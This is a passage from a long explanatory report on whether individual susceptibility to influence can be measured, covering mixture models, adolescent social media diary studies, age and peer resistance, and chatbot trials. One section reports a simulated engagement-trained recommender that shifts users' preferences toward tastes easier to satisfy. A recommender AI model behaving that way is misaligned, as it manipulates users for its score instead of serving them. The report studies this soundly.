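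Even a well-estimated β doesn't give the size of the effect on people's choices. If most people's tastes are so strong that they choose the same thing every time, habit has little room to act. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that four choices per person are enough to find the average effect of the last choice on the next one. With two options and no other influences, it works out as:

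average effect = (e^β − 1) × share of people whose first three choices are A, B, A or B, A, B

If β is 1 and 10 per cent of people have one of these histories, having chosen A last time raises the chance of choosing it again by 17 percentage points on average. The effect on any one person depends on α_i, which cannot be determined from a short record.

Fixed-effects methods allow people to have different tastes, but Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that these methods cannot recover the coefficients if people also differ in how strongly past choices affect them. The movers and stayers are an example. A stayer's history is always A, A, A, A or B, B, B, B, so only movers' histories contribute to the estimate. Movers choose by coin toss, so the estimate of β is 0, even though half the population never changes its choice. The stayers may have fixed tastes, or they may stick with whatever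 they chose first, and their records are the same in both cases.

The common β would also hide the 200 changeable users. To learn how people differ, researchers have to estimate the distribution of individual probabilities, and short records limit this too. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026), each person has a stable probability of each choice, and short records determine only some averages of these probabilities, such as their mean and the mean of their squares.

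For example, in one population, half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. In another, 32 per cent always choose A, 32 per cent always choose B, and 36 per cent toss a coin. The probability of choosing A has the same mean and variance in both populations, even though almost two thirds of the second are completely predictable and nobody in the first is. If each person makes three choices, any given history is equally common in both populations. With four choices, the frequencies differ only slightly, with 32.8 per cent of the first population choosing A every time, compared with 34.3 per cent of the second.

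### Sorting people into types

Mixture models assume that the population consists of a few types, each with its own transition probabilities. From unlabelled histories, the researcher estimates those probabilities, how common each type is, and which type each person probably belongs to. The standard method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess about the types, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each one, uses those results to re-estimate the types, and repeats the last two steps. If the first guess is bad, the algorithm can converge to poor estimates.

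Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, developed a better way to start. It covers Markov decision processes as well as simple chains, so types can differ in how they respond to an action such as a recommendation. The researcher supplies the number of types, and the method has five steps:

1. Take two stretches of each history, far enough apart to be almost independent, and estimate from each how often every situation leads to every next state.
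2. Combine these estimates across all histories to find the few directions in which the types' transition probabilities vary, and ignore the rest, which is mostly noise.
3. Measure the distance between every two histories in those directions and group the ones that are close together. The EM algorithm can then refine the groups.
4. Pool the histories within each group to estimate that type's transition probabilities.
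5. Assign any remaining histories to the type they resemble most.

The method combines information across people, so it can work with histories that are too short to fit a separate model for each person. Kausik and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it labels every history correctly if there are enough histories and they are long enough. The required number of histories grows in proportion to the number of states and to the square of the number of types. It also grows with 1/f², where f is the share of the rarest type, and with 1/Δ⁸, where Δ measures how far the types' transition probabilities differ. The guarantee requires 625 times as many histories if the rarest type makes up 2 per cent of people than if it makes up half. If the difference between types halves, it requires 256 times as many histories, each 64 times as long. Kausik and colleagues call these requirements conservative,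 so the method may succeed with fewer or shorter histories.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated histories of movement around an 8-by-8 grid. There were two types of grid, and in one a move was more likely to end in the worst neighbouring square. The method labelled 96.6 per cent of histories correctly on average, compared with 73.2 per cent for the EM algorithm with random starting guesses. Before any refinement by EM, the method's accuracy improved sharply once histories were about 60 to 70 steps long. That is nearly three times the 25 or so steps after which the starting point has little effect on the simulation.

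This clearly improves on the standard method, but people's preferences are a harder case because the guarantee requires a situation that keeps coming up and in which the types behave differently. A lasting conversion, like Bob's to conspiracy theories in the earlier example, happens at most once per person. Even if one type converts easily and another doesn't, a longer record adds nothing about how easily the conversion happened.

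For very short histories, no method can succeed. Miles and Webber (2024), in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, prove a lower limit on the share of people that any method will misclassify, even one that knows every type's true transition probabilities. For two types with shares μ₁ and μ₂, it is:

share misclassified ≥ ½ × (e^(−D₁₂) + e^(−D₂₁)) / (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂)

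D₁₂ and D₂₁ measure how easy it is to tell a history of one type from a history of the other, and both grow roughly in proportion to the history's length. As a rule of thumb, doubling the length squares the error rate, so an error rate of 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 100.

Real histories can be hard to classify even when they are fairly long. Miles and Webber split the song history of each of the ten most active users of the music service Last.fm into 75 pieces, then tried to sort the pieces by user. Their method was twice as accurate as the best earlier result they compared it with, but it still misclassified 45 per cent of the pieces when each was 100 steps long, and 30 per cent when each was 250 steps long. Most of the mistakes involved four users who listened to similar music.

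With 200 changeable users among 10,000, the lower limit after ten weeks is about 52 misclassified people, but even the best possible rule misclassifies about 186. Suppose the platform already knows that 2 per cent of users switch with probability 0.3 each week and the rest with probability 0.1. The best rule then labels a user changeable after at least five switches in ten weeks. It finds 30 of the 200 changeable users and wrongly labels 16 ordinary ones. This rule is correct for about 98.1 per cent of users, but labelling everyone ordinary would be correct for 98 per cent. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method finds rare types.

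After a year, the best rule finds about 165 of the 200, with about 15 false alarms. A mixture model can do much better than partial pooling, provided that its types are real, people stay in them all year, and the platform has learned each type's switching rate correctly. Those rates are hard to learn when one type is rare. In ten weeks of data, the changeable users increase the variance in the number of switches by about 8 per cent. With 1,000 users, the chance error in that variance is about 5 per cent, so the data would barely show that people differ, let alone that 2 per cent of them form a separate type.

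Choosing the number of types is also difficult. Miles and Webber's method starts with more types than necessary and removes those that the data don't support, which is convenient but could also remove a rare type. A small group that remains may just be people who don't fit the other groups. When they applied the method to the hourly speeds of 248 runners in a 24-hour race, they found one group that kept a steady pace (70 per cent) and another that started too fast (25 per cent). The remaining 5 per cent or so, about a dozen people, had nothing in common except erratic running.

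### Learning how users change with a neural network

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting each user's preferences with a neural network whose input is the items the recommender offered that user and the ones the user chose. The network estimates a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. It does not need predefined types or a separate model for each user.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained the network on choices. They assumed a formula in which a user is more likely to pick an item the better it matches their taste and the more of it the recommender offers. The network learned to estimate preferences that made the users' actual choices likely under this formula.

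To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it make an offer, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. They average many of these simulations to get a forecast. Two users with the same present taste can get different forecasts if they reacted differently in the past, so the network could in principle learn that some people are easier to influence. For a user with no history, it makes the forecast it would make for a typical user, much as partial pooling does.

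They tested this only on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten choices each. The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the simulation's true rules. It also forecast how the whole population would change with a recommender that was not in its training data. It was somewhat less accurate at predicting what would have happened to particular users if they had had a different recommender from the start.

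The test could not show whether the network detects unequal susceptibility, because the simulation made every user equally ready to change. Even if the users had differed, ten choices would have revealed little about each one. A more powerful network would not help, because the record contains too little information, as it did for the changeable users.

Carroll and colleagues then used the predictions to train recommenders that avoid unwanted shifts. The training score gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Without the last two parts, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on current preferences and −0.08 on initial ones, because it had drawn users towards a taste that was easier to satisfy. With all three parts, it scored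 5.28 and 6.21. These figures come from training and testing on the simulated users themselves, and training on the network's predictions gave similar results.

The penalty compares each simulated user with that user's own initial and alternative preferences, but training maximises the average score over all users, and the published results are averages over 1,000 simulated histories. Averaging does little harm when everyone changes in the same way, but if people differ, a recommender can raise its average score by slightly improving results for most users while greatly shifting the preferences of a few. For example, a change that raises the score by 0.1 for each of 98 per cent of users and lowers it by 4 for each of the other 2 per cent raises the average by 0.018, so training would favour it.

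## Whether susceptibility is a stable trait that can be measured

Identifying easily influenced people helps only if they stay easily influenced. If susceptibility changes over time, a platform that correctly identified its 200 changeable users in January might be protecting the wrong people by July. The best-studied case is adolescents' use of social media, where researchers have questioned the same people dozens of times and, in one project, repeated the process six months later.

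These studies are only indirect evidence about preferences, because they measured mood, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Nobody assigned the adolescents to use an app or stay off it, so the associations may not be effects of social media. But the studies show how hard it is to measure one person's sensitivity and whether a second measurement matches the first.

### A theory of who reacts to media

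Most of this work starts from a theory by Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*. They define a media effect as a change within a person that results from media use, and they include changes in attitudes and beliefs as well as in emotions and behaviour. The theory has four propositions:

1. Effects depend on three kinds of susceptibility. Dispositional susceptibility covers personality, values, motives and moods. Developmental susceptibility covers how mature a person is intellectually, emotionally and socially. Social susceptibility covers the influence of family, friends, school and culture.
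2. Media affect people through what happens to them during use, which may be thought, emotion or physical arousal.
3. The characteristics that make people react to some content also lead them to choose it.
4. Effects feed back. They change what people watch next, how they respond to it, and the characteristics that made them susceptible in the first place.

Under Valkenburg and Peter's third proposition, an aggressive teenager may both choose more violent games and react more strongly to each one. They report strong evidence that dispositions predict which media people use, but weaker evidence that dispositions change how people respond. They also suggest that people take in content more easily when it fits their existing views, and that it influences them more when family and friends agree with it.

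The theory leaves open whether susceptibility is stable. Its dispositions include both personality, which persists for years, and mood, which lasts for hours, and Valkenburg and Peter consider the line between lasting and passing characteristics blurred. Under the fourth proposition, one experience can also make a person more or less susceptible to the next. Almost any pattern of stability would fit the theory, so answering the question requires measuring the same people's susceptibility repeatedly.

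### Sixty-three teenagers for a week

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, recruited 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 from a Dutch secondary school. Six times a day for a week, the pupils received questions on their phones about how happy they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how long they had spent on their three favourite platforms in the past hour. They gave 2,155 answers, about 34 each. The questions distinguished active use, such as posting and sending messages, from passive use, such as reading messages and looking at other people's posts.

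On average, the pupils were not detectably happier or less happy after passive use. But the association between passive use and happiness ranged from −0.24 to 0.68 across individual pupils, on a scale that works like a correlation. Beyens and colleagues treated anything between −0.10 and 0.10 as no difference. By that rule, 46 per cent of the pupils felt better after passive use, 44 per cent felt no different and 10 per cent felt worse.

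These percentages depend on how the researchers measured exposure. They ran six analyses, measuring social media overall, Instagram and WhatsApp each as use or no use and as time spent. Only the analyses of any social media use and of time spent on Instagram gave evidence that pupils differed from one another. For time on Instagram, 74 per cent of the pupils felt no different with more passive use, 17 per cent felt better and 9 per cent felt worse. With only 63 pupils, the other four analyses could easily have missed real differences. The sample may also have left out the most vulnerable pupils, because only 42 per cent of those invited took part and those who did were fairly happy.

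The shares were different in larger studies. *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (Valkenburg et al., 2021) used the three-week survey of 387 adolescents described earlier. Time on social media had little or no association with self-esteem for 88 per cent of them, a positive one for 4 per cent and a negative one for 8 per cent.

A second paper from the same project, *Adolescents' social media experiences and their self-esteem* (Valkenburg et al., 2021), replaced time spent with how pleasant the experience had been. This time, 78 per cent of adolescents had a positive association with self-esteem, 19 per cent had none and 3 per cent had a negative one. Part of the change comes from a narrower definition of "none", between −0.05 and 0.05. But a positive association here also means that adolescents felt better about themselves after pleasant experiences and worse after unpleasant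 ones, so they were sensitive in both directions. An analysis of minutes spent would miss much of that sensitivity, because it would treat an hour of praise the same as an hour of insults.

The shares changed even more in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 479 Dutch adolescents kept a diary for 100 days in 2023, with about 92 entries each. For 60 per cent, days with more social media use tended to be worse in at least two of three respects (happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends) and better in none. Another 13.6 per cent had both positive and negative associations. Use of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with worse days, but use of Snapchat and WhatsApp was not.

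The rise from 10 to 60 per cent doesn't show that teenagers became six times as susceptible, because the diary study covered other platforms, older participants and three outcomes, and compared whole days instead of single hours. Over a whole day, the influence can easily run the other way, since a teenager who is ill or has fallen out with friends may spend the evening on TikTok.

### Knowing the share without knowing the members

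In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalysed the data on the 63 pupils. They counted a difference in happiness as meaningful if it was larger than 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, roughly the smallest change that people notice. They then asked which pupils' 95 per cent intervals lay wholly beyond that limit and, separately, what the model implied about adolescents in general.

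| Happiness after passive use | Original classification | Pupils identified with confidence | Implied share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 10% | 0% | 22.8% (8.3 to 38.6) |
| No different | 44% | 0% | 24.4% (16.5 to 36.6) |
| Better | 46% | 1.6% | 52.9% (36.1 to 69.0) |
| Inconclusive | not reported | 98.4% | does not apply |

Only one pupil had an association clearly outside the null range, and it was positive. The other 62 results were inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect. Yet the same model implies that more than a fifth of adolescents feel worse after passive use.

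The model can estimate what share of adolescents fall below a given value without identifying which ones do. It uses all 63 pupils' answers to estimate an average difference of 0.17 points, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across adolescents. In a bell curve with those values, 23 per cent of people fall below −0.14.

For any one pupil there is much less to go on. After partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the group mean, the 63 individual estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.27. The remaining uncertainty about a typical pupil is roughly:

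√(0.42² − 0.27²) = 0.32 points

A 95 per cent interval therefore extends about 0.63 points either side of the estimate. For the whole interval to lie below −0.14, the estimate would have to be below −0.77, which is about three and a half standard deviations below the average estimate. Even if 14 of the 63 pupils truly felt worse after passive use, the study would probably identify none of them. In the positive direction, the estimate would have to exceed 0.77, which should happen for about one pupil in 63 and matches the result.

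The original 10 per cent was probably too low because it came from counting how many individual estimates fall below a limit. Partial pooling makes the pupils look more alike than they are, so these estimates have a spread of 0.27 instead of 0.42. With the narrower spread, only about 13 per cent of a bell curve lies below −0.14.

Separate estimates would have the opposite fault. A correlation calculated from 34 answers has a standard error of about 1/√(34 − 3), or 0.18. If a pupil's mood had no connection with social media, the correlation would still fall outside the band from −0.10 to 0.10 by chance 58 per cent of the time, and the researcher would label the pupil as affected. Narrowing the 95 per cent interval to 0.10 on either side would take about 390 answers, or 65 days of six surveys a day with none missed.

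The population share is also uncertain. Its interval runs from one adolescent in twelve to almost two in five, and the calculation assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation could be the same if 14 per cent of adolescents felt 1.2 points happier after passive use and the rest felt no different, so that no one felt worse. A pattern that extreme would probably have been visible in the individual estimates, but 63 pupils are too few to rule out milder departures from the curve.

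Vuorre and colleagues also object that associations may differ between people because their circumstances differ. Suppose an app has no effect on either Noor or Sem, two teenagers. Noor looks at it after football training, when she is cheerful anyway, and Sem looks at it when he is bored. Noor's app use will be positively associated with how she feels, and Sem's will be negatively associated with how he feels. More answers would make both estimates more precise, and a researcher might become very confident that the two differ in susceptibility even though the app affects neither of them.

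### The reply from Amsterdam

Earlier in this dispute, Johannes, Masur and colleagues criticised the Amsterdam researchers in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* (2024) for describing the variation in their samples without generalising properly to a population. They advised researchers either to look for characteristics that explain why people differ or to commit to proper studies of individuals, including interviews.

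Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) replied to that earlier criticism in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*. They argued that researchers can study averages, subgroups and individuals in one analysis if each person supplies enough answers, preferably more than 50. In their experience, an individual association based on fewer answers reaches statistical significance only if it is at least 0.20. They also conceded that their early work, including the study of 63 pupils, had used a weak test for differences between people. They had checked whether a model that let people differ fitted the data better, but such a model almost always does.

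Their later method calculates a separate interval for each person's association. In the three-week study of 387 adolescents, 20 per cent had a negative association between browsing and well-being, but it was statistically significant for only 5 per cent. Another 20 per cent had a positive association, significant for 3 per cent. The method detects more individual associations when they are stronger. Social media use was associated with greater distraction for 76 per cent of adolescents, and the association was significant for 38 per cent.

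Valkenburg and colleagues think it safe to assume that social media reduce the well-being of 5 per cent of young people, which would be almost four million minors in the United States. They are right that a small average is no reason to dismiss harm to a minority. But a negative result in 5 per cent of participants is weak support for that estimate. Even if browsing had no association with anyone's well-being, testing each person separately at the usual significance level would still find about 2.5 per cent significantly worse off and 2.5 per cent significantly better off. The 3 per cent with a positive result is barely more than that. Partial pooling makes false alarms rarer, so some of the negative results may well be real.

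The share of significant results also depends on how long a study lasts. With twice as many surveys, more of the real associations would pass the threshold, even if no adolescent had changed. The 5 per cent is therefore the share of adolescents in whom this study could detect an association, and the true share could be higher or lower. Multiplying it by the number of American minors also assumes that the associations are causal and that pupils in the Netherlands resemble those in the United States.

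### The same adolescents six months later

If susceptibility is a trait, adolescents who react badly to social media in November should still do so in June. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) tested this with 297 of the 387 adolescents in *Changing or stable?*. These 297 completed three-week rounds of surveys in late 2019 and June 2020, giving an average of 97 answers in the first round and 73 in the second.

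The researchers estimated how strongly each adolescent's mood, self-esteem and closeness to friends were related to time spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour. They then calculated rank-order stability, the correlation between the estimates from the two rounds. It is 1 if the first round's estimates perfectly predict the second's, and close to 0 if they don't help predict them.

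They also sorted the adolescents into negative, null and positive classes, with cut-offs at −0.05 and 0.05. The last column of the table roughly estimates how many would keep their class if the two rounds were unrelated, assuming bell curves with the published means and spreads.

| Outcome | Stability of the outcome itself | Stability of its association with social media use | Kept the same class | Expected if the rounds were unrelated |
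|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.73 | 0.11 | 49% | 39% |
| Self-esteem | 0.68 | 0.25 | 51% | 43% |
| Closeness to friends | 0.72 | 0.05 | 32% | 28% |

Adolescents who were happy in the first round mostly stayed happy in the second, and those who felt close to their friends mostly still did. But how an adolescent's mood or sense of closeness followed social media use in the first round barely predicted how it would in the second. This correlation between rounds was statistically significant only for self-esteem.

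Pouwels and colleagues nevertheless estimate that stable factors may account for about half of the variance in the associations with mood and self-esteem, because about half of the adolescents stayed in the same class. But the proportion who stayed in the same class isn't a share of variance, and most of the agreement would occur by chance because so many adolescents are in the null class both times. If each estimate is the sum of a lasting part and a part specific to that round, and the spread is similar in both rounds, the correlation between rounds equals the lasting part's share of the variance, which would be 11 per cent for mood and 25 per cent for self-esteem.

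Those figures are probably too low, because noise in either round reduces the correlation:

observed stability = true stability × √(reliability in round 1 × reliability in round 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between people. Judging from the number of answers and the published spread, reliability for self-esteem was probably around 0.4 in each round. Even perfectly stable susceptibility would then produce a correlation of only 0.4, and the observed 0.25 would correspond to a true stability of about 0.6. The same rough calculation gives about 0.25 for mood and less than 0.1 for closeness to friends, each with a chance error of at least 0.1. So "about half" may be roughly right for self-esteem, although the number of people who kept the same class is weak evidence for it.

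The researchers also changed how they asked about social media. In the first round, they added up the time adolescents reported spending on eight kinds of activity. In the second, adolescents reported a single total. The change could have made stable associations look unstable, and Pouwels and colleagues suggest that their results may be a lower limit on stability.

The pandemic complicates the comparison further. Dutch schools closed between the two rounds, and the second began just after the first lockdown ended. The average association between social media use and closeness to friends rose from −0.02 to 0.09, perhaps because the apps had become the main way to keep in touch. The lockdown probably affected adolescents differently, which could change the correlation between the two rounds, whereas a uniform shift would not. Social media use was more positively associated with closeness afterwards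 among those who said the pandemic had harmed their lives. Susceptibility might have looked more stable in a calmer half-year, but a single six-month gap is not enough to separate the effects of the pandemic from ordinary change.

The instability matters for anyone who wants to help adolescents who react badly to social media. About 9 per cent had a negative association between social media use and self-esteem in both rounds, and Pouwels and colleagues think help should target these consistent cases. But about 6 per cent would be negative twice even if the rounds were unrelated. For mood, 3 per cent were negative in both rounds, about what chance would produce. Pouwels and colleagues sensibly warn against designing help for individuals based on a single three-week study.

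### Trait, period or situation

"A susceptible person" can therefore mean someone who reacts strongly for years, someone going through a period of reacting strongly, or someone in circumstances where many people would react strongly. All three would look alike in a week of surveys, but they correspond to different terms in the formula for preference change given at the start.

If susceptibility is a trait, it belongs in the "person" term. The same people would react strongly in different months and to different material, and one good measurement would stay useful for a long time. The best evidence of a trait in these studies is the correlation of 0.25 for self-esteem, which measurement error may have lowered. The evidence is weaker for mood, and there is almost none for friendship.

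A temporary period of high susceptibility is part of a person's current state. Pouwels and colleagues give the example of a teenager who enjoys social media while in a relationship and suffers from it after a breakup. Such a teenager may be highly susceptible for two months and about as susceptible as most people afterwards. Platforms could detect this only by measuring people repeatedly, and they would need to collect enough answers for each measurement before the period ended. That may be impossible if the period lasts three weeks and a precise estimate takes nine weeks.

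A user's situation depends partly on what the system did and partly on things outside the app. In the browsing study described by Valkenburg and colleagues, browsing was negatively associated with well-being for 25 per cent of the adolescents who felt envy while browsing, compared with 13 per cent of those who did not. Envy may reflect a jealous temperament, but it also depends on whose holiday photographs the feed shows. Changing the feed might therefore help more than searching for vulnerable users.

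Irmer and Schmiedek (2026), in *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, also suggest that what people experience matters more than the medium. They analysed two weeks of daily reports from 200 German children aged 10 to 14. Children whose mood worsened most on days when they felt that others had better lives tended to develop more depressive symptoms over the two weeks, but those whose mood worsened most on days of heavy social media use did not. Someone easily hurt by comparisons may be hurt at school as well as on Instagram, but unaffected by an app that shows only football results. Irmer and Schmiedek add that even daily reports mix passing reactions with lasting tendencies, such as a habit of seeing others as better off.

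To tell the three apart, researchers would need to randomly vary each person's exposure, for instance by switching a feature on and off in many randomly chosen weeks, and then repeat the experiment months later with different content. The persuasion trials described earlier can't do this for preferences, because they compare different people and follow each person only briefly. In the Canadian trial, people who trusted AI more changed their opinions more, but the trial doesn't show whether the people who moved furthest would do so again the next year or on another subject. Until someone has measured that, a finding that a person is susceptible should state when it was measured and which influence was tested.

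## Minors and heavy users

Nobody can yet reliably measure how easily a particular person is influenced, so platforms and lawmakers guess from observable characteristics, or markers. The two most common are being under 18 and spending many hours on a service. Either could identify people who receive more influence, people who react more strongly to the same influence, or neither. The difference affects which protections work. In the earlier example, a cap on recommendations would have helped Mira, who saw a great deal of true crime, but not Tom, who saw little and reacted strongly.

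### The impressionable years

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested two hypotheses about how age affects people's resistance to changing their attitudes. The "impressionable years" hypothesis is that people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become more resistant and stay that way for life. The "increasing persistence" hypothesis is that people gradually become more resistant as they age. Krosnick and Alwin estimated how stable attitudes were at different ages, using American election surveys, conducted between 1956 and 1980, that questioned the same people more than once. The results supported the impressionable years hypothesis.

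Young adults' attitudes may change more because young adults are more susceptible, or only because more happens to them as they leave home, start work and meet new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by studying reactions to Watergate, which young and old Americans lived through at the same time. Young adults still proved more susceptible. Exposure was only roughly equal, because some people followed the scandal more closely than others. But older people tend to follow political news more closely, which would make the stronger reaction of the young more striking.

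Young people might react more strongly just because they have less experience to weigh against anything new. If people judged politicians by the average of everything they had seen them do, the fifth act they saw would count for a fifth of their opinion, and the fiftieth for only a fiftieth. Susceptibility would then depend on how new a subject is to someone, and age would be a good marker of it only on subjects that older people know well. A pensioner who has never talked to a chatbot may have no more relevant experience than a teenager. The trials by Ashkinaze and colleagues fit this idea, since people who knew less about an issue came to feel closer to it.

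### Resisting friends

The popular belief that children become more easily led until about 14 and then less so comes mainly from studies of misbehaviour. Researchers asked children, for example, whether they would sneak into a cinema if their friends wanted to. The answers reflect both how easily friends sway a child and how willing the child is to break rules anyway.

In *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence*, Steinberg and Monahan (2007) asked more than 3,600 Americans aged 10 to 30 to choose the description that fit them better from each of ten pairs. One pair, for example, contrasted people whose friends can easily change their minds with people whose friends can't. Neither description was meant to sound better than the other. Average resistance, on a scale from 1 to 4, barely differed between ages 10 and 14. It then rose from 2.91 at 14 to 3.23 at 18, and changed little up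 to age 30.

Steinberg and Monahan point out that conformity depends on both the pressure to conform and the ability to resist it. If resistance stays level from age 10 to 14 while friends demand more conformity, children will conform more without becoming any easier to influence. In early adolescence, then, getting older means more exposure to pressure rather than more susceptibility to it. However, a 14-year-old seems more susceptible than an 18-year-old.

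These findings all rest on self-reports, but there is some evidence from behaviour. Among young offenders whose closest friends were in their twenties, those with low resistance scores had a 33 per cent greater increase in aggressive offending over six months than those with high scores. Steinberg and Monahan also cite a 2005 experiment by Gardner and Steinberg in which people played a game involving risk with or without friends present. Having friends there doubled risk-taking among people in their mid-teens, raised it by half among university students, and had no effect on older adults.

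Resistance varies much more within each age group than between age groups. If scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of adults aged 23 and over are less resistant than the average 14-year-old, or 18 per cent after a rough correction for random error in the answers. Suppose a tenth of a platform's users are 14 and the rest are 23 or older. About three quarters of the users who are less resistant than the average 14-year-old would then be adults, so selecting users by youth would miss most of the susceptible ones, even if age is a real marker of susceptibility.

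### A Facebook experiment on who follows a friend

Randomising exposure is the cleanest way to find out whether young people are more susceptible. Aral and Walker (2012) did this in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, using a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the app, such as by rating a film, it automatically sent a notification with installation instructions to a random selection of that person's friends. Over 44 days, the activity of 7,730 users produced 41,686 notifications, and 976 of their 1.3 million friends installed the app.

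Friends often like the same things, so some would have installed the app without prompting. Aral and Walker therefore estimated how often each kind of person installed it spontaneously and how much a notification added to that rate. Because the notifications went to randomly chosen friends, the added effect measures susceptibility and not a difference in exposure.

Susceptibility fell with age. After a notification, people over 31 installed the app at a rate 18 per cent lower than people who gave no age on their profiles. This comparison is awkward because people who hide their age may be unusual, and it doesn't show how far under-18s differ from adults. Relationship status made a bigger difference, although nobody proposes special protection on that basis. Engaged people were 53 per cent more susceptible than single people.

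The experiment is good evidence that age predicts susceptibility to some degree, and it is consistent with the Polish chatbot trial described earlier, in which older people were influenced less. But installing a free film app is a small decision, so it shows very little about who would change their values after months of talking to a chatbot.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

The closest evidence on children and chatbots comes from Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed them two short conversations in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored his or her ideas for a group project. In both, the chatbot suggests talking to the group again. In the "relational" version, it replies in the first person, with sympathy, praise and a promise to be there at any time. In the "transparent" version, it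 is supportive but more factual, and reminds the pupil that AI doesn't experience feelings.

The two conversations were almost the same length, and each family member read them in random order. Kim and colleagues then asked which chatbot the children would rather use and which one the parents would prefer. The table leaves out people who wanted neither or weren't sure.

| Preferred chatbot | Children | Parents |
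|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Children felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), trusted it more and found it more human. It also scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a bigger gap than the 0.31 for trust, although only the trust gap was statistically significant in Kim and colleagues' analysis. Their conclusion that the children found both chatbots equally helpful is therefore shaky, and so is the implication that designers could remove the warmth without making the chatbot seem less helpful.

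Children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. They also had worse peer relationships than children who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents.

The anxiety scores suggest a less alarming reading. Children who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51.3, close to the general population's average of 50, while those who preferred the transparent one averaged 44.9. Only about 35 children were in the second group, so the difference may come more from a few unusually calm children not wanting a warm chatbot than from anxious children wanting one. For family relationships, where a higher score is better, the relational group averaged 46.6, somewhat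 below the norm, and the transparent group averaged 51.9.

Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether either conversation changed what the children wanted. A child who likes the warm style may choose it more often and so receive more of its influence. But a study of preferences can't show whether that child would also change more than others after the same number of conversations.

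### Why trials rarely include minors

Researchers can recruit an adult online in minutes, but to recruit a child they need both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. Kim and colleagues had to recruit parents, get their consent, and ask them to pass a link to their children, who then agreed to take part themselves. American research rules also restrict studies that expose children to more than minimal risk, and a trial of whether a chatbot makes children dependent on it is hard to present as minimal risk.

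Asking parents also affects which children take part. A teenager who talks to a chatbot about trouble at home may not want a parent to know, and a parent who gets on badly with a child is less likely to fill in a survey about their relationship. The children left out may well be the ones researchers most want to study.

Companies can avoid some of this by testing changes on people who already use their services. The youngest quarter of the age range in the Facebook experiment was under 18. But such tests give companies control over what anyone learns about children, and testing notifications about films is easier to defend than testing emotional attachment. Most claims about how chatbots change minors therefore rely on trials with adults, studies of social media, or individual cases. Age checks and teen versions of chatbots are based on the same limited evidence.

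### Three explanations of heavy use

Heavy users receive more influence by definition. If they also turn out lonelier or more attached to a chatbot than light users, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

1. Use causes the change. Someone spends evenings with a chatbot instead of friends and becomes lonelier.
2. The change causes use. Someone becomes lonely after moving to a new city and turns to a chatbot for company.
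3. Something else causes both. Someone loses a job, which means fewer colleagues to talk to and more free time to fill.

A survey on a single day would find the same correlation in all three cases. Limiting hours would help in the first, might take away a comfort in the second, and would not address the underlying problem in the third. The first and second can also reinforce each other, as in the spiral described earlier.

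Even if the first explanation is correct, heavy users may not be more susceptible, because they could change more simply by being exposed more. To show that they are more susceptible, a researcher would have to increase or reduce exposure by the same amount for heavy and light users and compare how much each group changes.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to use a special account for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in the mode of interaction (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and the subject of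 conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

Participants randomly assigned to text averaged 4.35 minutes of use a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice, which was 42 per cent more than for text. How long people use a chatbot therefore depends partly on its design, and a person may be a heavy user of one chatbot and a light user of another.

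In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues also reported that, after adjustment for time spent, the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. This adjustment undoes part of the randomisation, because people who spend the same amount of time on voice and text may be different kinds of users. Someone who types for ten minutes a day is probably unusually keen, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for ten minutes may be an ordinary user drawn in by the voice. These small differences therefore deserve little weight.

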